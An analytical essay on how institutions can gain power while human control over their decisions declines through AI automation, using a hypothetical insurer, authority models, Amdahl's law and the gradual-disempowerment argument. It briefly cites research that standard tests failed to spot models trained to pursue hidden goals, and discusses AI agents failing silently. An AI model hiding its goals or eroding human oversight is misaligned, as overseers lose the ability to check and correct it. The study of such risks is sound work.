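# Human Control Inside Institutions That Grow More Powerful Through Automation

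## What it means for an institution to gain power while its people lose control

An institution is an organization with its own decision procedures and lasting roles, such as a company, an agency or a court. Institutions can grow more powerful while the people inside them decide less. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this easier, because software can make decisions itself or prepare them so fully that a person only approves them. Most writing on the subject concerns whole economies and states, but the same thing can happen inside one firm, where it is easier to measure.

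Consider a hypothetical insurer over three years.

| Hypothetical insurer | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human decision-makers | 500 | 100 |
| Claims decided | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Paid to claimants | 2 billion dollars | 6 billion dollars |
| Claims signed by a person | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |

In Year 3, the hypothetical insurer's five-member board also passes 12 rule changes without amending any of them. AI drafted nine of the 12.

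The hypothetical insurer's claims and payments both tripled. The average payment stayed at 2,000 dollars per claim, so payments grew because the number of claims did. Now 2,400,000 claims a year take effect without anyone's signature, more than twice the total the insurer handled in Year 1.

### Outward power and human control

Outward power is an institution's capacity to change what happens to people and things outside it. Human control is the degree to which people inside the institution could change its decisions, and would when they had reason to. The hypothetical insurer gained outward power while human control over its decisions declined, at least for claims.

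An institution's outward power and its people's control can change independently. If the hypothetical insurer had tripled its outward power by hiring, it would have needed 1,500 people at Year 1's pace of 2,000 claims each, and a person would still have signed every claim. A town licensing office that issues as many permits as last year, but now lets software grant them, has lost human control and gained no outward power. Putting a clerk back on every permit would restore that control without changing the office's outward power.

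In the definition, "could" means more than having a legal right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organization that keeps its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, but finds it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The hypothetical insurer is in roughly that position by Year 3. Its managers have the authority to switch off the claims software at any time, but 100 people working at the old pace would process only 200,000 of the year's 3,000,000 claims. According to the same paper, organizations can avoid this outcome, because fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed procedures for switching over all make an interruption less disruptive. An assessor should therefore ask both who has the right to order a shutdown and what would happen in the month after it.

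In the table, a human decision-maker is a person with the authority, information and time to change a decision before it takes effect. Someone who gets a monthly summary of paid claims doesn't qualify, nor does someone who has a thousand files to approve in a morning. The law mostly assumes that such people make the decisions. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out that agencies increasingly rely on AI to generate, interpret and execute policy, while the legal standards for delegating power, giving reasons and reviewing decisions in court still presuppose human officials. A rule that requires an official to give reasons works less well when the official is passing on reasons that software wrote.

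Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over what is decided. Real authority usually lies with whoever has the information, and economists have modeled how it can be separated from formal authority. A constitutional monarch is a familiar example of someone with formal authority but little real authority. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud asked how kings who began with absolute power and owned everything ended up as figureheads with very little room to maneuver. Such a change can happen without any single event marking it.

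The hypothetical insurer's board still has all its formal authority. Whether it has real authority depends on what its members would have done with a bad draft. If they would have passed that too, their vote is ratification, meaning they would approve a proposal whether or not it was sound. The board passed twelve changes without amending any, which is consistent with ratification but also with a careful board that received twelve good drafts. The record doesn't point to AI in particular either, since the board also left the three drafts written by people unchanged. Counting amendments can't settle the matter, because the two kinds of board differ in how they respond to an unsound proposal, and the record may not contain one.

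### Members, owners and corporate actors

This distinction predates the worry about AI. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, a paper better known in its 1971 version, the sociologist James Coleman (1968) distinguished members' power to start or block collective action from the whole body's power to act, and gave formulas for both. His example of a body with little power to act was the United Nations Security Council. Each permanent member can block a resolution alone, which gives that member a great deal of control over the Council but leaves the Council able to do very little. Coleman found that the Council had been nearly immobilized from the start and that its later enlargement reduced its power to act further.

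The Council is close to the reverse of the hypothetical insurer, where the body acts on more people every year and its members stop very little. The comparison is limited because, as Coleman himself stated, his analysis covers the power that the rules give and doesn't predict how people will behave. If the insurer's board votes by simple majority, any three members can reject a draft in Year 3, just as in Year 1, so an analysis of the voting rules would show no change. Any control the board lost was due to changes in what its members know and how they use their votes.

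Forty years before Coleman, the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied a similar separation in American companies. Means (1931) laid the groundwork in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, which proposed that economists distinguish ownership (having an interest in an enterprise) from control (having power over it) and management (acting for it). For example, a child who inherits a business owns it while a guardian controls it. Means defined control of a corporation as the actual power to select its board of directors, whether or not that power has a legal basis.

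His two extreme cases show how much the separation of ownership from control could vary. Henry Ford and his family owned all of the Ford Motor Company, and Ford also controlled and managed it, so a very large company can stay in one person's hands. The Van Sweringen brothers stacked holding companies, each owning a controlling stake in the one below, which let them control eight major railroads with combined assets of over $2 billion by investing less than $20 million.

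Berle and Means extended this in their 1932 book *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. *Berle and Means revisited* (Mizruchi, 2004) reports that they examined the 200 largest nonfinancial US corporations and found that in 88 of them (44 percent), no single owner held as much as a fifth of the stock. They classed these firms, which held 58 percent of the group's assets, as controlled by their managers. They worried about the public as well as shareholders, because a small group at the head of an enormous organization could build or destroy communities without answering to the people who formally elected it or to the public that depended on it.

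Later research complicates the claim that managers escaped their owners' control. If they had, one would expect manager-run firms to pursue profit less. According to Mizruchi, the most comprehensive study, by Robert Larner, found only negligible differences in profit between owner-controlled and manager-controlled firms. A study of the 500 largest American manufacturers in 1965 found that falling profits were the strongest predictor of a chief executive's dismissal, and that who controlled the firm made no significant difference. Mizruchi cautions that profit rates are a questionable guide to motives, since firms face different obstacles. Historians have also challenged how widespread the separation of ownership and control was. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, survey that literature and concede that ownership patterns varied a great deal, but still consider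 the separation an appropriate reference point for American public companies.

So owners do seem to have lost control, but this seems to have changed what firms did fairly little, probably because markets and creditors kept pushing managers in much the same direction. It is important to know when people inside an institution have stopped making the decisions, but that alone doesn't show that the institution now behaves differently.

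In a later article, Coleman generalized Berle and Means's point. He described property as combining a right to benefit with a right of use, which is direct control over actions. When people invest in companies or join unions and associations, they hand over the right of use in the expectation of larger benefits, and they lose power as a result. His books extended this argument to society as a whole. *Power and the Structure of Society*, according to Kirkus Reviews (1973), divides society into individual people and "corporate actors" and finds that the corporate actors seem to have more power. *The Asymmetric Society* traces a growing imbalance between persons and corporate bodies over about a century.

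All of this assumed that institutions need people to act for them, which hardly needed defending at the time. Coleman (1981), in *Authority*, wrote that corporate actors, being intangible, must act through natural persons. He also held that subordinates can always choose whether to obey, however harsh the penalty for refusing, because they directly control their own actions. A company could take a great deal of power from people in general and still need particular people to carry out each act. But no adjuster has to agree to a denial among the hypothetical insurer's 2,400,000 unsigned claims, so none can refuse. Automation can therefore leave no particular person in control, unlike the change Berle and Means described, in which control passed from one group of people to another.

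### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas, Duvenaud and three others, bases an argument about the whole of society on the loss of that dependence. It begins with the claim that economies, states and cultures are now "fairly aligned" with people, meaning they broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will.

Institutions keep serving people partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human labor and thought, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. Wages have made up around 60 percent of American national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent, so an economy that failed people badly would also be failing its own workers and customers. States needed taxpayers and soldiers,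 which gave rulers a reason to educate people and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse orders.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI does the work, people will have less influence over institutions because they will have less labor to withhold and less money to spend. They offer "rentier states" as a partial precedent: governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them. Some systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did. The systems also affect each other, as when companies turn profits into lobbying, so a failure in one can spread. If enough of them drift in the same direction, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case unable to secure the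 basic means of survival. This could happen without an AI rebelling or a person planning it, because firms that insist on close human oversight may lose to competitors that don't.

For much of this process, people would still appear to be in charge. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ostensibly make the decisions but ask AI systems what to legislate, how to word it and what the existing law is. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) goes further and predicts an equilibrium in which people keep their votes and formal authority after actual power has moved elsewhere. The hypothetical insurer's board, with its nine AI drafts, would be a small example of this.

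The argument concerns what happens when people stop being needed across a society, so it applies less to a single institution than it might seem. An insurer that no longer needs most of its adjusters still needs customers who can leave, a license from a regulator, and courts that people run. Its dependence on them may keep it paying fair claims for years, much as outside pressure kept manager-run firms pursuing profit. The argument becomes more worrying for any one firm as its customers, regulator and courts automate too.

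The economist Tyler Cowen questioned whether humans were ever in control to begin with. He added that a lone individual has always had almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies rarely unite to exploit such people because the powerful don't collude well enough. He saw no argument that AI systems would collude against humans either, and thought lasting checks and balances were more likely.

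Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, replied that the argument doesn't require anyone to have been in sole control. He argued that human preferences and decisions still mainly shaped outcomes, though some people's counted far more than others', and that systems that strayed too far from them broke down because they needed people's cooperation. He also answered that Kulveit and colleagues never assume collusion, because competition among AI systems, each pursuing the goal somebody gave it, is enough to push people out of decisions.

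The reply on collusion seems right, since the argument relies on competition throughout. The rest assumes that owners will increasingly set AI systems to act autonomously because those who don't will lose out. Mowshowitz thinks the paper should have stated this premise, which is a forecast that Cowen could reasonably reject. Mowshowitz also isn't fully persuaded by the paper's mechanisms. He doubts that the link between taxation and representation matters much, and puts more weight on people's ability to refuse work or rebel.

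Checks and balances may also depend on the leverage that people stand to lose. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers whether institutions can protect people who have become much weaker than AI. Institutions can do so by making conflict damaging to the stronger party, but they last only while that damage stays large relative to what the AI can produce. Laws that still bind after people have lost their leverage would protect them, though it would then matter whose interests the enforcer serves.

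Cowen's question is still a useful corrective when assessing a real institution. The hypothetical insurer's 500 people in Year 1 presumably worked under rules that most of them had no say in, and some probably signed without reading. Year 1 is a baseline, and treating it as a time of full human control would exaggerate how much control people later lost.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the change as it happens. Their measures for the economy include AI's share of national output (counted separately from labor and capital), the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. The last applies most directly inside an institution, but they define neither "major" nor "primarily", and the hypothetical insurer's result depends heavily on both definitions. If its major decisions are the 12 rule changes, the fraction is zero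 when the board's vote counts as making the decision, and 75 percent when drafting does. If they are the claims, the fraction is at least 80 percent, the share that takes effect without a person's signature. It could be higher, depending on what the people who signed the other 600,000 did.

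## Why automation moves decisions away from the people in charge

Human control at the hypothetical insurer can decline without anyone choosing to give it up. The software may hold more information about each claim than the managers do, the staff have less time per claim, and any step that waits for a person becomes the slowest. Automation can also give the people at the top more control, so an assessor needs to know when to expect each outcome.

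### The better-informed party decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, models how real authority separates from formal authority. A principal has the right to choose a project, and a subordinate can investigate the options and propose one. Some options are so bad that nobody would choose without information. The principal has probability E of learning what the options are worth, and the subordinate separately has probability e.

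If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favorite. She can't check it, but she accepts if their interests are close enough that his favorite is better for her, on average, than doing nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore decides in (1 − E)e of cases.

Suppose the principal is informed with probability E = 0.1 and the subordinate with probability e = 0.9. The principal then makes an informed choice in 10 percent of cases. The subordinate decides in 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9), when he is informed and she is not. In the remaining 9 percent, neither is informed and nothing happens. The principal has formal authority over every decision, since she could have rejected any of the subordinate's proposals, but she has real authority in only 10 percent of cases.

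Their interests may not have to be very close. If a proposal that suits the principal gains her 100 dollars and one that doesn't loses her 50, she does better by accepting than by doing nothing whenever more than a third of proposals suit her. Her approval is still ratification, but it's a sensible response to what she knows. A long run of approvals therefore needn't mean that managers are lazy. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, cite the model in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* when they warn that a person's formal approval may not mean that a person made the decision.

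E and e depend on how hard each party works to become informed. If B is the value of the principal's favorite project to her, and α is the fraction of B that she gets from the subordinate's favorite, her gain from being informed is (1 − αe)B. With α = 0.9, a rise in e from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts that gain from 0.55B to 0.19B. A more capable subordinate therefore gives her less reason to investigate, so E falls and she loses real authority over still more decisions.

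Some of the assumptions in Aghion and Tirole's model fit AI badly. In the model, a subordinate investigates because he hopes to get his way, so he tries less if the principal often overrules him. This gives managers a reason to stand back, but that reason hardly applies to software, whose knowledge depends on its training, data and computing power. Managers can check an AI system as often as they like without discouraging it. Incentives still matter for the people who work alongside the system. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) describes a model in which a firm may resist delegating to AI even when the AI performs better, because delegation weakens employees' incentive to invest in their own judgment.

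In the model, the subordinate also makes no proposal when he is uninformed, whereas AI systems often produce an answer anyway. A columnist in The Irish Times writes that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks unaided) tend to fail silently where other software would crash or display an error message. If the subordinate in the example always makes a proposal, and the principal can't tell which proposals are guesses, she accepts in 90 percent of cases instead of 81 percent, and one in ten of the proposals she accepts is a guess.

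Finally, the principal is supposed to know roughly how well the subordinate's interests match hers, but buyers of AI systems often can't. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to pursue unintended goals. The match can also change when a vendor updates the system. And a single system repeats the same mistake across every file it handles, while 500 adjusters would make different mistakes.

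Despite these problems, the model gives assessors good reason to ask where the approver's information comes from. If the software that recommends denying a claim also writes the only summary the reviewer sees, E may be close to zero no matter how carefully the reviewer reads.

### Less time for each decision

E depends heavily on time. If each person works 1,600 hours a year, the hypothetical insurer's 500 people have 800,000 hours for 1,000,000 claims in Year 1, or 48 minutes per claim. In Year 3, 100 people have 160,000 hours for 3,000,000 claims, or 3.2 minutes per claim.

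Suppose it takes half an hour to learn enough about a claim to judge it. In Year 1 the staff had time to do that for every claim. In Year 3, even if they are just as conscientious, they have time to do it for only 320,000 claims. That is about 11 percent of the total, close to the E of 0.1 in the example above.

The average doesn't show how staff divide their time among claims. If they spend all of it equally on the 600,000 claims that a person signs, each gets 16 minutes. If they instead give 150,000 difficult claims the old 48 minutes each, the other 450,000 get a little over five minutes each. The second arrangement might be much better if the software correctly identifies the difficult claims. But then the software also determines which claims get the most attention, which is a form of agenda control (power over which options reach the people who choose).

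The figure of 3.2 minutes is an upper limit, since it assumes that the staff only decide claims. According to *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), the main idea of cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that emerged in the early 1980s, is that automation changes people's work and adds new tasks rather than just leaving them with less to do. Somebody at the hypothetical insurer has to monitor the software, investigate its odd results and maintain the rules it applies.

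Some evidence of this comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which the company itself published, found that reading everything their Claude agents produce would take even non-technical employees half their work week. Employees responded by building tools to make the agents' work visible and by monitoring the agents' pipelines. Brian Elliott, a consultant and former executive at Google and Slack, told an Irish Times columnist that he runs no more than two or three agents at once, though he has heard that engineers should run ten. That is one person's experience, and people may get better at managing several at once.

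Pistillo and colleagues argue that volume and speed push reviewers who can't keep up either to approve work without real scrutiny or to hand the review to more AI agents. The first might appear in an institution's records as approval times that shrink while volume grows, and the second as a new automated check placed ahead of the human reviewer.

But less time per decision doesn't always mean less judgment. If the adjusters spent 40 of their 48 minutes in Year 1 collecting documents and typing, they had eight minutes left to think about the claim. Sixteen minutes with a well-prepared file would be an improvement. An assessor therefore needs to know how people spent their time in the earlier period, which job descriptions may not show.

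### The last human step

The third mechanism is about speed. Amdahl's law, based on an idea the computer engineer Gene Amdahl set out in 1967, limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. When p is 0.9, even infinitely fast machines can make the whole process at most ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before.

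Automating a step becomes more attractive as more of the other steps are automated. If a process has ten steps in sequence, and each takes a person an hour or a machine a minute, automating the first step cuts the total from 600 minutes to 541, which makes the process about 11 percent faster. Once nine steps are automated, the one left to a person is quite likely to be the approval. Automating it cuts the total from 69 minutes to 10, which makes the process almost seven times as fast.

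Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that as AI wrote more of the company's code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck. The company now also has an automated reviewer check proposed changes before they can merge, which needn't replace human review. In its employment study, Anthropic reports that "Claude sessions amount to around 80% idly waiting for human input", which Pistillo and colleagues quote as evidence that people have become the bottleneck.

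By Amdahl's law, a session that spends 80 percent of its time waiting would run five times as fast if people answered instantly, and about 1.7 times as fast if the wait were halved. These are limits for one session and don't describe Anthropic's output. An idle agent may cost very little, and an employee running several sessions will leave most of them waiting. Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* that the company's staff are also spending more time in meetings, which would leave sessions waiting. Hochstein points out that Anthropic's study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

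The idle time is also evidence that people still make some decisions, since the sessions wouldn't otherwise wait for them. It is stronger evidence of a reason to remove the human step than of its removal. There is some movement toward removing it. Anthropic found that human interventions per internal coding session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December of one year.

Competition pressures institutions to pursue the possible gains from automation. Pistillo and colleagues argue that holding back becomes a greater disadvantage with each automated step, and that the disadvantage is greatest for leading AI companies, which expect that an early lead could become a lasting one. Kulveit and colleagues rely on the same pressure in their argument about whole economies.

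How far this applies elsewhere depends on whether the institution competes on speed. If a claimant waits three weeks for a repair estimate, removing a 16-minute review hardly changes when the money arrives. An institution can also relieve a bottleneck by hiring more reviewers, who can work on different claims at the same time. And if the aim is to save wages, removing the last hour of human work saves no more than removing the first. The bottleneck argument is strongest where steps must follow one another, delay is expensive and extra reviewers are hard to find, which describes AI research better than insurance.

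Competition can also favor keeping a review that prevents expensive errors. At an assumed 60 dollars an hour, a 16-minute review costs 16 dollars, or 0.8 percent of the hypothetical insurer's average payment of 2,000 dollars. The review is worth paying for if it saves the insurer more than that per claim. However, the insurer mainly counts errors that cost it money, such as overpaying a claim. When it wrongly denies a claim, the claimant bears most of the loss unless they appeal or the regulator steps in. I expect competitive pressure to preserve checks on overpayment longer than checks on unfair denial, so an assessor should find out which kind of error the remaining reviewers look for.

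### How automation can strengthen the people in charge

Software can also strengthen human control by raising E. If better summaries cut the time needed to judge a claim from 30 minutes to ten, the hypothetical insurer's staff could properly judge 960,000 claims in Year 3, or 32 percent of the total, instead of 11 percent. Software can also find things that people missed. Anthropic examined past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. A manager with such a tool knows more than one without it, as long as the tool doesn't just repeat the judgment of the system it checks.

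Software can also carry out the rules of the people in charge more faithfully than employees do. Coleman observed that subordinates can always choose whether to obey. An adjuster can use that choice to protect a claimant by refusing to deny a fair claim, but can also weaken the board by ignoring its rules. In Year 1, rules from the hypothetical insurer's board had to be applied by 500 people who could each read them differently. In Year 3, software can apply the same rule to millions of claims on the day it takes effect, so the board may have gained control as the adjusters lost discretion.

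The third argument is that automation frees people for larger questions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in a typical coding session, people make most decisions about what to do and Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. The more expertise a person brings, the more work Claude does per instruction. If this carries over to other work, each person would direct much more activity but decide fewer of its details.

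The figures for the hypothetical insurer make this plausible. One percent of its staff time in Year 3 is 1,600 hours, or 133 hours of study for each of the 12 rule changes. Staff have very little time for each claim but plenty for each rule, and the rules govern all 3,000,000 claims. A board that used those hours to test draft rules on old claims could have more control over payments than its predecessor had through hundreds of adjusters.

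I think this is the best argument against treating a fall in the number of individually decided cases as a loss of control. But it only works if people spend the time on the rules and would notice when a rule produces results they didn't intend. Adjusters who handled claims by hand would come across badly written rules in the course of their work, but once software applies the rules, somebody has to look for such rules deliberately. AI also drafted nine of the hypothetical insurer's 12 rule changes, so the information problem that arises with claims may also arise with rules.

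### What limits how much one person can oversee

Economists have long studied the related question of how many subordinates a manager can supervise, which they call the manager's "span of control". In the classical models, managers can supervise more people when communication is easier. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, asks what happens when AI makes routine supervision easier but some consequential decisions still need a person.

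In Farach's model, each subordinate takes up a fraction c of the manager's time, so the largest possible span is 1/c. AI shrinks the routine part of c but not the remainder, f, which is the share spent on decisions whose alternatives nobody can easily try out before committing. The model sets c = f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + γK), where c₀ is the value of c without AI, K is the firm's stock of AI and γ is how effectively it reduces routine work. In a newsroom, for example, AI can draft briefs, but an editor still has to decide whether to run a contested story.

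The table uses invented numbers. A manager without AI spends a tenth of her time on each subordinate, and f is either zero or 2 percent of her time.

| Routine supervision left after AI | Largest span if f is 2 percent | Largest span if f is zero |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10 | 10 |
| A tenth | 36 | 100 |
| A hundredth | 48 | 1,000 |

If f is 2 percent, the span never exceeds 50, however good the AI becomes, but if f is zero, the span can grow without limit as the AI improves. In the long run, the span therefore depends more on how much human judgment each additional subordinate or case requires than on how much routine work AI removes.

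Farach also shows that a fixed duty can't limit the span by itself. A board that must approve an annual plan spends the same time on it whether the plan covers one million claims or a hundred million. Only a duty that grows with the workload ties the institution's size to the number of people. If a person must spend 16 minutes on every fifth claim, the average is 3.2 minutes per claim and one person can cover 30,000 claims a year. The hypothetical insurer's 100 people are exactly at that limit in Year 3, so it would need to hire if claims grew further, which it would never need to do if its only duty were to have the board approve the rules.

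Farach assumed these values of f and didn't measure them in firms. The model also describes people supervising people, and Farach cautions that supervising AI agents would need a separate test. Other models give different paths. According to Farach's summary of a 2026 model by Xu and colleagues, spans of control narrow at first and widen later, so an early rise in the number of supervisors wouldn't show that people are keeping control permanently.

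The evidence from actual firms mostly concerns their management structure. Farach cites Ewens and Giroud, who studied more than 3,100 American public companies and found that they cut layers of management after adopting AI. Wider spans of control would produce fewer layers, but the finding doesn't show whether the remaining managers make more decisions or only supervise more people. An older study by Bloom and colleagues found that information technology decentralized firms while communication technology centralized them. So technology has no single effect on who makes decisions, and much probably depends on whom a tool informs.

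Espinal Maya makes a similar point about AI by imagining two manufacturers that buy the same technology. One sends the AI's recommendations to supervisors, who instruct the workers. The other lets workers question and override the recommendations, and does better. In the model, arrangements like the second maximize profit when enough of the workforce has skills that AI can enhance, but firms underinvest in these arrangements because some of the benefits go to others. There is little direct evidence, since only 14 of the 120 papers in Espinal Maya's review dealt with who holds decision authority.

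Automation is likely to strengthen the people in charge when it reduces the time needed to judge a case by more than the time available falls, when they have information from outside the system making the proposals, and when they use the time they save to work on the rules. It is likely to weaken them when cases multiply faster than anyone can examine them and the system making the proposals also provides the only account of each case. Competition makes the second outcome more likely where customers reward speed and mistakes harm other people.

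The optimistic reading of Farach's model also depends on f staying constant, and the bottleneck argument is a reason to doubt that it will. An institution often chooses which decisions count as consequential, and the more it has automated, the more it gains by counting fewer. If the hypothetical insurer required a signature on one claim in 50 instead of one in five, each person could cover 300,000 claims a year instead of 30,000, with no improvement in the software.

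## Deciding whether an institution counts as a unit of human influence

Any measure of human influence needs a unit of influence, meaning the holder of that influence, which can be a person, a group, an institution or humanity as a whole. The choice of unit can determine whether influence appears to rise or fall. The hypothetical insurer's payments tripled by Year 3, so if the insurer counts as a holder, human influence over claims also tripled. If only the people who sign claims count, human influence fell by 40 percent, from 2 billion dollars in payments to about 1.2 billion.

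Philosophers have long debated whether an organized group can be an agent with judgments and goals that aren't simply those of its members. An assessor can leave much of that debate open, because an institution can itself hold power without that power being human.

### Why institutions might count

The argument for counting institutions has four steps:

1. A measure of influence should include whatever settles what happens to people.
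2. Institutions settle a great deal of it, through procedures that no single member controls.
3. Institutions persist while their members change, so no list of people picks out the same holder over time.
4. An institution's judgments can differ from those of every member, so polling the members won't show what it will do.

If all four steps hold, a measure that lists only people is incomplete. Few people would dispute step 2. Step 3 fits the hypothetical insurer, which has 400 fewer decision-makers than in Year 1 but is still the same company with the same obligations. Past decisions also constrain later ones. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine a political party that announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defense. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier announcements bear on that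 decision even if different members made up each majority.

Step 4 is more surprising. List and Pettit illustrate it with a case from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires that a valid contract existed and that the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
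| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition for liability while a majority also rejects liability. If the court counts only the votes on liability, it finds the defendant not liable by two votes to one. If it counts the votes on each condition and draws the conclusion that follows, it finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. List and Pettit call this a discursive dilemma. A group sometimes can't follow the majority of its members on every question and still hold a coherent position.

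The contract case doesn't quite establish step 4, though, because any coherent set of judgments the court settles on is one that some judge already holds. If the court finds the defendant liable because both conditions hold, for example, it agrees with Judge 3 on everything. With two conditions this always happens, because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) has a case in which either of two grounds would be enough for a retrial. There too, voting on the grounds produces one judge's complete set of views.

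Three conditions are enough for a group to reach a decision that every member opposes, because three majorities needn't have a member in common. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay raise to buy a safety device. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Worker 1 doubts that the device works, Worker 2 doubts that the danger is serious, and Worker 3 can't bear the loss. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so if the workers vote on the conditions, they give up the raise even though all three oppose doing so.

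List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They assume that each member has complete and consistent views on a set of logically connected propositions. No procedure can then do all of the following:

- accept any combination of such views
- always produce a complete and consistent group view
- give every member equal weight
- settle each proposition by the same method, using only the members' views on that proposition.

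A group has to give up at least one of these. It could require a supermajority of more than two-thirds, which prevents contradictions when there are three propositions. But with three judges that means unanimity, and the judges in the contract case don't all agree on any proposition, so the court would have no view.

Members can also undo the result by voting tactically. If Worker 1 thinks the danger is serious but votes that it isn't, that condition fails and the workers keep their raise. In *Collective Agency and Positive Political Theory*, Moen argues that treating groups as agents hides the importance of strategic voting and agenda control, and that theorists who model politics formally should keep explaining groups through individuals.

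The workers' case should make an assessor cautious about step 4. The group can reach a decision that nobody wants, yet any one of the workers could stop it, so a gap between an institution's judgments and its members' judgments doesn't show that people have lost control. The gap is more worrying when someone else writes the conditions. Whoever splits a question into conditions and has the group vote on those can sometimes get a result that every voter opposes. At the hypothetical insurer, software may have chosen the conditions for the board when it drafted most of the rule changes.

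### An institution as a kind of AI system

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives a more direct argument that some institutions are agents. Its first premise is that people can't make sense of how certain organizations behave without treating them as agents. Economists model firms as maximizing profit, for example, and scholars often model the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as rational players in a game. The second premise is that if we can't explain something's behavior without attributing a property to it, we have provisional grounds for believing that it has the property. Physicists have the same kind of grounds for believing in gravity. We therefore have provisional grounds for believing that some organizations are real agents. A crowd of pedestrians isn't one, and neither is a group of workers who merely strike together, because we can explain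 their behavior without treating the group as an agent.

An opponent can reply that a firm's "wants" are a useful fiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* concedes that false theories sometimes explain much, but still treats explanatory power as initial evidence that the wants are real. It adds that courts hold tobacco companies responsible for their actions, which seems to presuppose that the companies literally had intentions.

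By List's modest standard, an agent needs some representation of how things are, some goals, and a capacity to act on both. Organizations and software can both meet this standard, and List suggests that group agents are a special case of AI systems, with "hardware" that is social instead of electronic.

But List also distinguishes groups from AI systems. A group's judgments may match none of its members', but they still depend entirely on those members' judgments and the group's procedures. An AI system's judgments don't depend on anyone else's in that way. Its designers and operators influence it causally, much as parents influence an adult child, and it can then run with little or no human input.

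If an institution gradually replaces its people with software but keeps its goals and procedures, it can remain an agent by List's standard throughout, even as fewer of its judgments depend on those of any member. Automation therefore makes it more reasonable to treat the institution as an agent distinct from its people, and less reasonable to call its power human.

To show that an institution's influence is human, the argument for counting institutions needs a fifth premise, that an institution's power is human because people exercise it. Coleman could assume this, but it doesn't hold for the hypothetical insurer's unsigned claims.

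### Why only people might count

The main argument against counting institutions begins with the reason for measuring human influence at all:

1. Human influence matters because people have interests that it can protect.
2. Institutions have no interests that matter in themselves.
3. Power therefore counts as human influence only to the extent that people can use it.

List accepts the second step even though he believes in group agents. He thinks corporate rights are only derivative. For example, a university may own buildings because that helps it serve people, whether or not the university matters in itself. He argues that a thing must at least have the potential for conscious experience to matter in itself, and that we have very good reasons to think existing organizations lack that potential. So an assessor can accept that the hypothetical insurer is an agent and still refuse to count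 its power as anyone's influence.

Methodological individualism is the separate claim that we can explain whatever a group does through what its members think and do. Its simplest version, which equates a group's view with the view most of its members hold, fails in an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. A company has a dress code committee and a phone committee with the same members. All of them think spandex is unsuitable for the office, and all know that they agree. The dress code committee may hold that view while the phone committee holds no view on clothes, so a committee's opinion can't consist only of its members' opinions.

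Botting (2011), in *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis*, argues that discursive dilemmas show only that an explanation through individuals has to include the group's procedures. In one of his examples, from the philosopher David Copp, a prison board votes three to one against a security measure, and a riot follows. Each of the three had a good private reason for voting no, so each may have an excuse that the board lacks. Botting accepts that a group can be responsible for something when its members have excuses, but he calls this a weak form of autonomy, because the group's responsibility still depends on obligations that its members had.

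Botting's reply works well for a committee of people but is harder to apply when software denies a claim. The members' judgments and the voting rules don't explain the denial, so an individualist has to trace it to the people who chose, trained or approved the software. Those people caused the denial in some sense, but they may never have formed a view about a claim like that one.

Individualists could instead follow the philosopher John Searle, who holds that all intentions exist in individual minds, but that some have the form "we intend" and don't reduce to a set of separate intentions. People who run for shelter when it rains each intend to get dry, while actors who run for shelter in a scene intend to do it together. This explains teamwork without assuming a group mind. But it doesn't make an unsigned claim a human decision, since nobody needs to have intended anything about that claim,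 alone or together.

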